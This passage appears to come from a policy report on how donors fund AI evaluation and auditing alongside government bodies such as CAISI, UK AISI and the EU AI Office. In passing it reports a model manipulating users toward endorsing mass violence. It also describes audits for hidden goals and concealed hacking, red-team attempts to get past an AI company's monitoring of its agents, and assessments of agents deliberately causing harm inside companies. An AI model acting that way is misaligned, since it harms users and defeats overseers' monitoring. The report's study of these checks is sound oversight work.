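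A large budget increase would provide a better test. Under the 2027 request, CAISI would expand its work on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological threats, and NIST would add 34 AI posts. Much of that work overlaps with what outside evaluators already do. If Congress approves the money, a researcher could check whether donors then give less for cyber and biological tests than for tests of other risks, such as manipulation. Congress would determine the timing of the increase, but its vote would partly reflect advances in AI that donors can also see.

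### The grants of early 2026

Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, runs a pooled fund for global catastrophic risks. *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (Founders Pledge, 2026) describes five grants totaling $1,164,600, of which about two-thirds ($763,000) went to evaluation. Founders Pledge argues that CAISI, UK AISI and the AI Office "need to subcontract or rely on outside expertise" just to do their basic jobs.

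The largest grant, $500,000, went to FAR.AI, a non-profit founded in 2022 that does technical research on AI safety. FAR.AI had built a test of whether a model will try to talk a user into something harmful. Using this test, FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although the model refused when asked for the same thing directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The grant pays for FAR.AI to develop new manipulation evaluations for a consortium serving the AI Office.

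Apart Research received $200,000 for similar work. It was running a six-month task force on manipulation for the AI Office. The grant paid for a small team to produce the measurements the office would need before 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against frontier developers. Members of Founders Pledge gave $100,000 towards each of the two grants, and the pooled fund supplied the rest.

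Evaluators have few other customers for tests of manipulation. Founders Pledge says that Google is the only major developer whose published safety framework tracks manipulation as a separate capability. Other companies therefore have little reason to buy such tests. Before the AI Act, a donor who paid for one had to hope that a company would act on the result voluntarily, as Google did. The same test is worth more when a regulator can act on the result, which is the complementarity that the theory describes.

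The third evaluation grant, $63,000, went to the EvalEval Coalition, a group of about 400 members hosted by Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI. Two testers can get different scores for the same model on the same benchmark because they set it up differently, and if neither recorded the settings, nobody can tell which score to trust. To address this, the coalition designed a standard format for recording results, which CAISI adopted. Founders Pledge's grant pays for the next step, a public dashboard where researchers and officials can compare results.

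CAISI adopted the format before this grant, so the grant can't be the reason. But CAISI was still using a tool that outsiders built, much as the British and American institutes did with Cybench. If it had designed a format itself, it would have paid for the work out of its $10 million.

Founders Pledge gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for opinion polls, press work and shared messaging among groups that favour AI safety, partly to defend UK AISI. Founders Pledge believed that political support for the institute had weakened under the current government, and that rebuilding it later would cost far more than protecting it now.

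With this grant, a donor is trying to influence how much the government spends, which reverses the usual question about crowding out. The Treasury announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI a few months later, and if the campaign had caused even 1% of that, it would have paid for itself more than ten times over. There is no public evidence that the campaign caused any of the increase, and the Treasury had plenty of other reasons for it after a summer of serious AI security incidents. But a researcher who finds donations and public budgets rising together has to consider that the donations may have raised the budgets.

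The fifth grant, $301,600, went to Future Matters, a Berlin non-profit that coordinates about 130 organisations working on AI policy and biosecurity. It has little directly to do with evaluation.

### A duty without the money to carry it out

Lawmakers usually set a regulator's duties and its budget at different times. The AI Act set a date for the AI Office's enforcement powers to begin, whether or not the office had working tests by then. To be ready, the office turned to outside groups, which had to hire staff and start building months before the deadline. Donors helped cover the difference between what that work cost and what the office had paid by then.

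The American government has created a similar gap. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to evaluate frontier models' cyber capabilities before release, with up to 30 days of early access. CAISI's budget for that year was already fixed at $10 million. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the following month that CAISI could use more money, partly because people with the right skills earn much more in private companies.

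It matters to a donor whether the government pays a nonprofit late or pays it too little. Suppose a nonprofit spends $600,000 on building tests and the government pays it $600,000 six months later. A loan would have been enough to get the nonprofit through those months. If a donor gave it the money outright, the nonprofit ends up with $600,000 to spend on something else. But if the government pays only $400,000, someone else has to cover the remaining $200,000 with money that won't be repaid.

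Founders Pledge writes that the non-profits needed "near-term funding" before the deadline, which sounds more like late payment than underpayment. But it does not give the value of the AI Office's contracts, the share of costs they cover or when the office pays. If the office pays in arrears, as the UK's Challenge Fund normally does, a small non-profit can run short of cash even when the office intends to pay in full.

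These grants suggest that giving a regulator new duties attracts donations, or crowds them in, but that fully funding those duties would displace some of them. The AI Act created a use for manipulation tests, and donors responded to the law and a deadline by paying for more of them. More public spending could have had the opposite effect. If the AI Office had paid the full cost in advance, FAR.AI and Apart would have had no gap to fill, and Founders Pledge could have used its $700,000 elsewhere.

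Founders Pledge's fund also covers risks other than AI. If the AI Act had never passed, it might have given the $700,000 to another cause, or it might have funded FAR.AI anyway because of the Gemini test results. The fund emphasized the August deadline, which makes the first possibility more likely, though a funder explaining its grants has good reason to make them look urgent.

### FAR.AI's other donors

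*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists FAR.AI's main funders in 2025 as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a Washington research centre) and the AI Safety Fund, which the AI developers' industry body supports. None of these funders is a government. They committed the money that year, but it may arrive over several years.

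FAR.AI planned to use the money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, train at least 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops. Only part of this is evaluation. It also planned a team to work with the British, American and European institutes on ways to check developers' safety claims. So its donors were already partly funding help for governments before Founders Pledge made its grant.

The $500,000 grant is less than 2% of what FAR.AI had just raised, so FAR.AI could perhaps have paid for the European work itself. In that case, the grant in effect paid for whatever FAR.AI would otherwise have cut. But large foundations often restrict their grants to particular projects, so FAR.AI may have had little unrestricted money. We would need the terms of the earlier commitments to find out.

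### Epoch AI's donors and government customers

Epoch AI, which built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, publishes more about its income than most evaluators. It lists donations of $70,000 or more by month and the organisations that have hired it. The table totals the Coefficient Giving grants listed in Epoch AI's *Funders*.

| Year | Grants from Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $1.96m |
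| 2023 | $7.11m |
| 2024 | $4.13m |
| 2025 | $8.57m |
| 2026, to October | $26.07m |

The first three rows are only weak evidence of crowding out. Grants fell by 42% in 2024, the first full year of the UK institute, and Epoch AI first lists the British government as a customer in 2024/25. But one $6.9 million grant from April 2023 makes up nearly all of the 2023 total, and it may have covered more than twelve months. The jump in 2026 calls for the same caution. The October grant of $22,732,096 is almost exactly a third of the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving announced, so it is probably the first of three yearly instalments.

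Epoch AI lists three government customers. It advised DSIT in 2024/25 and the AI Office in 2026, and in 2025 it analyzed successive generations of AI chips for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Epoch AI doesn't give prices, but it says the list may leave out work worth less than $30,000.

The list doesn't describe any of this government work as an evaluation. The customers that bought tests or benchmarks were mostly companies, including Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI. Epoch AI's case therefore doesn't show what happens to donations when a government buys evaluations. It does show that government customers don't necessarily put off a large donor, since Coefficient Giving's grants to Epoch AI grew sixfold between 2024 and 2026 as Epoch AI took on more government customers.

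### Are donors subsidising governments?

One objection to grants like those for FAR.AI and Apart is that governments should pay the full cost of their own work. The European Commission has far more money than Founders Pledge. If the Commission needs manipulation tests to enforce its law, each dollar donated for them saves European taxpayers a dollar they could easily have afforded, and leaves less for projects that no government would fund.

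Subsidies can also keep future public budgets too low. When an agency gets $1 million of work for $500,000, its officials have no reason to ask for $1 million the next time, and legislators may conclude from the results that the budget is adequate. This could matter a good deal in Washington, where Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill, withdrew his $100 million amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Donors who quietly cover part of the cost make it harder to find out how much the agency needs.

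Grants can also hurt other evaluators, because an organisation with a generous donor can charge the government less than a rival that has to recover all its costs, even if the rival does better work. The rival may then leave the market or seek donors itself.

To avoid this problem, Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that it is not "inadvertently subsidising the work of our partners", and it spends any profit mainly on public research. Under this policy, the government helps pay for work that donors would otherwise have to fund. The policy is easier to follow for an organisation with many customers and a large foundation behind it than for a small team that needs a first contract from a regulator.

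Supporters of the grants can reply that withholding them would not have made governments pay. CAISI cannot spend money that Congress has not given it, and the AI Office could not have run a new tender and received finished tests within weeks. Without the grants, the AI Office would probably have started work with worse tests, or with none for manipulation. $700,000 is also a small price if it improves how the EU supervises every frontier developer that sells there.

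Donors also have much more reason to pay for designing a test or a data format than for running the finished test on each new model. Design is mostly a one-off cost, and researchers and other governments can use the result too, so the donor buys a public good even if the AI Office is its first user. Running the test is routine enforcement with a predictable annual cost.

For the grants of early 2026, the reply seems stronger than the objection, because the deadline was close and most of the work was new. The reply would be weaker if Founders Pledge had to pay for the same evaluations again in 2027, after the AI Office had had a full year to budget for them. Donors could guard against that by asking evaluators to state in their bids the full cost of government work and how much of it donations cover. The AI Office and CAISI would then have a realistic figure for their next budget requests.

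## The Alignment Project: a government fund that philanthropies joined

In July 2025, UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, and invited philanthropists to contribute. Donors and governments could instead have avoided paying for the same work by having the state test models and donors pay for alignment research, which has fewer obvious customers in government. Under that division, a foundation that moved its money from evaluators to alignment researchers after 2023 would have been leaving evaluation to the state.

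The British state was already paying for some research of this kind. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had announced a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI the year before, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Transformer, which Open Philanthropy funds, also estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The new fund, worth about $20 million at its launch, was therefore large compared with the biggest donor's recent spending, but about half the size of the $40 million call for safety research that Open Philanthropy opened in 2025.

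### Smaller grants came first

UK AISI announced its first grant scheme at the Seoul summit in 2024. The scheme focused on the systems around AI models, such as hospitals, energy grids and financial markets. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, 20 projects won up to £200,000 each, so the awards totalled at most £4 million.

The March 2025 Challenge Fund was closer to evaluators' work. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* put its budget at £5 million and listed misuse of AI and human oversight among its subjects. At the size of its grants, that would fund between 25 and 100 projects. METR's grant from UK AISI may have been for one of them.

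### How the Alignment Project works

The fund supports research on how to build AI systems that don't try to do dangerous things, and how to stop any that do try. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants of up to £1 million, computing credits, and venture capital for companies with commercial ideas. Researchers at universities, non-profits and start-ups anywhere in the world could apply.

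Applicants first sent a short proposal. UK AISI assigned one of its researchers to each shortlisted team for about four weeks to help improve the plan and budget. A separate panel then assessed the full application. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each backer could also score applications by its own criteria and set its own grant terms. The Alignment Project is therefore more like a shared application process than a single fund, and a foundation could use it to find projects it would have wanted to fund anyway.

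The backers also made up for some of the limits on government funding. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects funded directly by the institute last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. Only some of the backers would accept applications from companies, which could receive investment in exchange for shares.

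### What payment in arrears means for a small non-profit

The fund covers all of a project's eligible costs, including a share of rent and administration. But like the Challenge Fund, it pays monthly in arrears, once the grantee has reported on its milestones. It may make one payment in advance in exceptional cases.

Suppose a non-profit wins £450,000 for a year's work and spends £37,500 a month. It reports at the end of January and the government pays a month later. By then the non-profit has also paid for February, so it has spent £75,000 before it receives anything. If officials query the first report and pay two months late, it will have spent £150,000 before the first payment. A university could easily cover this, but a non-profit with six staff and no savings could miss its payroll.

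The non-profit must also pass a financial check, and UK AISI will not proceed with an applicant that looks unstable. So the organisations that most need the money may be the least able to get it, unless a donor has given them a reserve. The non-profit recovers the reserve when the government makes its last payment, and can then use it to support the next grant. A donor's £75,000 could therefore make several government grants possible, which is a reason to keep giving to a non-profit that wins public money.

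The fund also does not pay for staff training, lobbying or equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends, leaving those costs to donors. Applicants may combine its money with other grants if they declare them.

### The first round

UK AISI announced the results in February 2026. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* adds that the winners came from eight countries.

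By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, or an average of £450,000 a project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, so the extra money may have paid for nearly half of the awards. But with only £15 million, UK AISI could have funded more than 33 projects by making smaller grants, and the average may include computing credits as well as cash.

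Many of the winners are academics from outside AI safety. For example, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. Stanford researchers won at least three awards, including one for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

None of the three projects that UK AISI highlighted comes from an evaluation non-profit, which is unsurprising because the fund asked for ways to reduce risks rather than measure them. The two kinds of work overlap, though. One Canadian award went to Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, who is developing statistical methods to estimate how often a model fails when failures are too rare for ordinary testing to find. This is essentially evaluation research, and Open Philanthropy had listed the same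 problem among its favourites in its $40 million call for proposals.

Several of the fund's backers are AI companies, so an evaluator that refuses such companies' money, as METR does, would need to know which backer's money it was getting. Under British subsidy rules, even a non-profit may count as an enterprise if it sells services in a market, and it may then be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in subsidies of this type over three financial years. An evaluator that earns fees to depend less on donors could therefore lose access to public grants.

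### Who put in what

The backers include governments, companies, philanthropies and investors, but few have published a figure.

| Backer | Type | Joined | Known contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Government | 2025 | Leads the fund; share not published |
| UK Research and Innovation; ARIA | Government | 2025 | Not published |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute, through the research charity CIFAR | Government | 2025 | Up to C$1m, for Canadian projects |
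| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Government | 2026 | Not published |
| Amazon Web Services | Company | 2025 | Up to £5m in computing credits |
| Anthropic | Company | 2025 | Computing resources; value not published |
| OpenAI | Company | 2026 | £5.6m |
| Microsoft | Company | 2026 | Not published |
| Schmidt Sciences | Philanthropy | 2025 | Not published |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Philanthropy | 2026 | Not published |
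| Renaissance Philanthropy | Philanthropy | 2026 | Administers OpenAI's grant; own share not published |
| Halcyon Futures; Safe AI Fund | Grants or investment not specified | 2025 | Not published |
| Sympatico Ventures | Grants or investment not specified | 2026 | Not published |

None of the published sums comes from a philanthropy. Renaissance Philanthropy may not have given any money, since its only known role is helping to administer OpenAI's grant.

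OpenAI's £5.6 million made up 47% of the £12 million increase. That leaves £6.4 million for Microsoft, the Australian government, the three other new backers and any founding backer that gave more. The Government of Canada (2025) put the original total at £15.9 million, which would leave only about £5.5 million. Even if philanthropies had given the whole £6.4 million (about $8.6 million), that would be less than 3% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety, security and field-building in 2025.

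The headline figure for the Canadian contribution may overstate what it adds. *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025) described the contribution as up to C$1 million, reserved for Canadian research. CIFAR then chose four projects to support through its own AI safety programme. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that each would receive up to C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The first year therefore costs at most C$660,000, or about £360,000. CIFAR's programme already supported 12 other projects, and it might have funded something similar without British involvement.

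### Would donors have funded the work anyway?

A gift to a joint fund is additional if the field ends up with more money than it would otherwise have had. Suppose a foundation gives the Alignment Project £1 million but would have given £800,000 of it to other alignment researchers if the fund had not existed. The fund grows by £1 million, but alignment research gains only £200,000.

Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, was already funding AI safety research when it joined the fund. It had announced its own programme in February 2025 and had awarded more than $10 million to 27 projects, according to Schmidt Sciences (2025). It had also supported the safety research of Yoshua Bengio, a prominent Canadian computer scientist. One of the 60 Alignment Project grants went to LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, while he was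 one of the fund's advisers. Schmidt Sciences may not have paid for that grant, but the overlap shows that the fund chose partly from researchers its backers already knew.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, so almost all of its money would have gone to AI safety with or without the Alignment Project. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* lists more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants. The fund supports evaluations and audits as well as alignment research, so its contribution to the Alignment Project might otherwise have gone to an evaluator. In that case, the Alignment Project would have drawn philanthropic money from evaluation to alignment. The fund has not said what else it would have done with the money.

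The best argument that some of the money was additional is that the fund reduced donors' need for grantmaking staff. A shortage of grantmakers had limited what Open Philanthropy could fund, and smaller donors are likely to have the same problem. UK AISI offered them proposals that experts had already reviewed, in subjects where few donors could judge the work themselves. Money that might have gone unspent for a year could go straight to researchers.

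OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* makes this argument about the company's own grant, saying the money would increase the number of vetted projects the fund could support and would not influence how it chose them. At the average grant size, OpenAI's £5.6 million ($7.5 million) pays for about 12 projects. The claim is believable because 41 shortlisted proposals went unfunded even after the increase. But OpenAI might otherwise have given the money to outside researchers by another route.

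Private money could also have displaced public money. If UK AISI had been ready to put in another £5 million but held back once OpenAI joined, the fund would be no larger than it would have been without OpenAI. UK AISI has not published its share for either date, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened.

I think the specialist philanthropies mostly redirected money that would have gone to AI safety anyway, and that the companies are the more likely source of new money. This makes the Alignment Project weak evidence that government spending attracts philanthropy. It is better evidence that donors and the state don't divide the work cleanly, because they chose to pay for the same research through the same fund. Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, is not on the list of backers and has kept making its own alignment grants.

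OpenAI's grant also makes UK AISI a slightly weaker substitute for an independent evaluator. The institute tests OpenAI's models before release and now relies on OpenAI for about a fifth of the funding for its largest known grant programme. The money goes to outside researchers, not the institute's testers, so the conflict is milder than if OpenAI paid for the tests. But a donor who wants models checked by someone with no ties to the companies now has slightly more reason to fund METR.

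### The second round

In February 2026 UK AISI promised to open a second round that summer. By August, a notice on *The Alignment Project* website said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to run further academic grant programmes. The notice gave no reason for the change and named no successor. The extra £120 million that the Treasury announced in October could pay for a successor, but UK AISI does not appear to have committed any of it to alignment grants.

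If UK AISI meant "academic" literally, the next grants may go only to universities. Non-profit evaluators and independent alignment groups would then have to rely more on donors.

The missing round also gives a rough test of crowding out. If donors treat government alignment grants as a substitute for their own, they should give more when those grants stop. Coefficient Giving gave far more to alignment in 2026, but its $160 million grant to Resolution alone is more than four times as large as the whole Alignment Project, so replacing a lost British round can explain only a small part of the increase.

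## Audits of models and companies: whether philanthropic money moved there

A donor who thought governments were testing models adequately could have moved money to audits instead of alignment research. Auditors look for hidden goals in a model or examine a company's safety practices, and governments do little of either. Donors have given more to audit work since 2023, but most of the traceable money went to METR, which also tests what models can do. No funder appears to have said publicly that it moved to audits because governments had taken on evaluation.

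### Three kinds of examination

For a model that is good at hacking, capability evaluators test whether it can break into a network. Alignment auditors look for signs that it would try this without instructions and conceal the attempt. Company auditors check whether the developer's monitoring would catch the attempt, who would get the alert, and whether that person could stop the model.

| | Capability evaluation | Alignment audit | Company audit |
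|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Often only a way to send the model prompts | Training data, earlier versions of the model, records of its reasoning and use | All of these, plus security systems, governance records and interviews with staff |
| Staff needed | Subject experts and engineers | Machine learning researchers | A mix of researchers, security testers and professional auditors |
| What governments do | UK AISI and CAISI test models | UK AISI studies related questions, such as whether a model can hide its abilities | No government appears to run full audits |

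*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside testers have reached models only through an interface for sending prompts. Testers can measure an ability this way, but they learn almost nothing about how the company uses the model internally, where it may run with fewer restrictions than it does for customers.

The EU comes closest to requiring company audits. Under its code of practice for the most capable models, developers should bring in qualified outside evaluators, so officials don't have to do the evaluations themselves.

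Governments could do more of this auditing later. Charnock and colleagues point out that on-site inspection is routine in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where public inspectors do much of it. A donor who pays for company audits now may be funding work that the state will eventually take over.

### How far current assessments fall short

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep access to non-public information and would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

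Brundage and colleagues rank audits by how much confidence they justify, on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 is the best of current practice, in which outsiders test particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, auditors would see more internal information, rely less on the company's word and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which would give governments enough confidence to base an international agreement on the result.

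More capability testing would not close this gap, because a government could test a finished model many times without learning whether the company had ignored a warning from its own staff during training. Audit findings also go out of date quickly, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want findings to lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on change, which means paying for continuous monitoring as well as occasional reports.

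They ask philanthropists, governments and AI companies to fund the research needed for Levels 3 and 4. They also argue that with private auditors, society would not have to rely entirely on governments having enough expertise and capacity. A donor who accepts this has a reason to fund auditors no matter how much the government spends on testing. But several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and other groups that stand to gain from more demand for audits.

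### Where the money went

The clearest case of philanthropic money for auditing is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank co-founded by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. It had raised $7.5 million when it launched in January 2026, according to Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). It was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, so it had enough to fund that plan for about 14 months.

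AVERI's named donors are Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the AI Underwriting Company, Geoff Ralston, and Craig Falls. None of them has published how much they gave. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the funding, so Coefficient Giving gave at most $3.75 million of the $7.5 million. That maximum is about 1% of what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety, security and field-building in 2025.

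Some of these donors have reasons to support auditing that are unrelated to government tests. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks and writes standards for its customers, and it needs someone to check whether those customers comply. Brundage says he supports auditing because, at OpenAI, he saw companies making up the rules for outside scrutiny as they went along.

AVERI also accepts donations from current non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. METR now refuses such donations. An employee whose donation METR refused could have given the money to AVERI instead, and this would look like a donor moving from evaluation to auditing even though METR's rule was the cause.

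AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a regular auditor. Most of its money pays for standards, tools and policy work that would help other organisations do audits. METR does far more work inside companies and has raised far more money. In August 2026 it reported raising $71 million in six months, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic contra los peligros*. That is more than five times its revenue for all of 2024.

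| Recipient | Donor | Date | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI | Eight named donors and some AI company staff | By January 2026 | $7.5m | Building the field of auditing |
| METR | Many donors | Six months, reported in August 2026 | $71m | Capability evaluation and company assessments |
| RAND | Coefficient Giving | September 2025 | $10m | AI evaluation and testing |
| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving | October 2026 | $22.7m | General support, including benchmarking |
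| University of Illinois | Coefficient Giving | After December 2024 | Not published | Methods for secure audits |

The RAND figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026). The University of Illinois grant is for zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An auditor could use one to confirm facts about a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and what developers guard most closely. Longterm Wiki's *University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign — Zero-knowledge Proofs for Secure AI Audits* describes the grant as a follow-up to support from December 2024.

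Other groups publish less. For example, Fathom lists the assurance group Eticas alongside AVERI in its governance work, without giving a sum.

Coefficient Giving's choices are the most useful evidence here because it funds both auditing and evaluation. It added a modest amount for auditing but kept funding evaluation, giving RAND $10 million nearly two years after the UK institute opened and increasing its support for Epoch AI a year after that. It would have had little reason to do so if it had decided to leave evaluation to governments.

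### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's recent work shows how an organisation can move towards auditing without any funder changing its priorities. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside an AI company will deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

METR organised the assessment around means, motive and opportunity. Means were the harmful actions the agents could take, motive was why an agent might try, and opportunity depended on each company's controls. The report therefore combines examinations of capability, alignment and controls for a single risk.

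The companies let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts. Chain of thought can show that a model planned to deceive someone even when its final answer looks harmless. METR also reviewed non-public evidence about how well the companies controlled their agents. It wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they did not control METR's conclusions.

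METR's trial went well beyond an ordinary capability test but was not a full audit. It did not aim to cover misuse by customers or the theft of models, and readers have to trust METR where a company kept the evidence private. The scope was narrow because METR was trying out a method, and donors paid for the work.

METR can also audit an argument without testing a model. That same month it reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report about the danger of AI systems automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions. METR (2026) published both its original review and a version that took account of Anthropic's planned changes, with an appendix explaining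 the differences.

A government institute could also do this kind of review, though it may hesitate to criticise a company it relies on for early access, a pressure METR also faces.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR ran the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. The test exposed several weaknesses Anthropic had not known about.

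METR and Redwood Research conducted the next audit, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. They had only six days on site and could not query the model involved. The material was so extensive that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. More donations would have paid for more analysts but would not have given them access to the model.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators permanently. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord that encourages independent assessment.

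Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes METR as the only evaluator so far in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without permission.

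OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally. Apollo's agreement is the easiest to compare with METR's at Anthropic, because Mowshowitz (2026) quotes its terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | Charnock and colleagues recommend | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
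|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Enough expertise for the areas covered | Six | Six |
| Duration | Continuous | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Comparable to staff doing similar work | Broadly comparable to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, records and researchers |
| Publication | A detailed report at least every quarter | No prior approval | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow, and never because a finding is unfavourable | Limited categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |

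The agreement provides for public reports, as Apollo's principles call for. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Critics think these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that embedded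 assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

The other agreements are narrower. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this covers less than METR had proposed. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it looks more like consulting than an audit.

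OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that managers ignored a risk, since it would mostly protect the company's reputation.

Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn, and two believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC article. Either way, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs may now hesitate to speak to an assessor.

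Wider access makes each donation more useful, because the same evaluator can now examine things that no outsider could see in 2023. METR reported raising $71 million a month before the companies made their pledges, so the pledges can't explain that money. It also isn't clear that government spending on evaluation produced the pledges, which followed serious security incidents and public pressure.

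### Who pays for an embedded team

METR's donors pay for its team at Anthropic because METR takes no compensation for assessing companies. AVERI's planned budget is about $460,000 per employee per year. At that rate, a team of six would cost roughly $2.8 million a year, and similar teams at five developers would cost about $14 million. Donors could afford this for now, but charity is a strange way to pay for checks on some of the richest start-ups in the world.

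Donors may reasonably pay to establish the practice of embedding evaluation teams in AI companies. A company that paid for the first such team might have chosen a friendlier evaluator and set a weaker precedent. Once everyone accepts the practice, the case for charitable funding is weaker, and the remaining problem is how to charge developers without letting them buy leniency.

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" from 2028. Developers normally pay the auditors they retain, so the law adds a third source of money alongside donors and governments. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), the law also requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of the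 developers. The state's interpretation of that requirement will determine how an auditor can take a developer's fee and still count as financially independent.

The audits cover compliance with one section of the Act, which among other things requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They are narrower than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose. Other states have done less. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets evaluators seek official recognition but does not require developers to hire them, and Connecticut is setting up a voluntary pilot with up to five evaluators. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Department of Commerce.

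### The problem with choosing your own auditor

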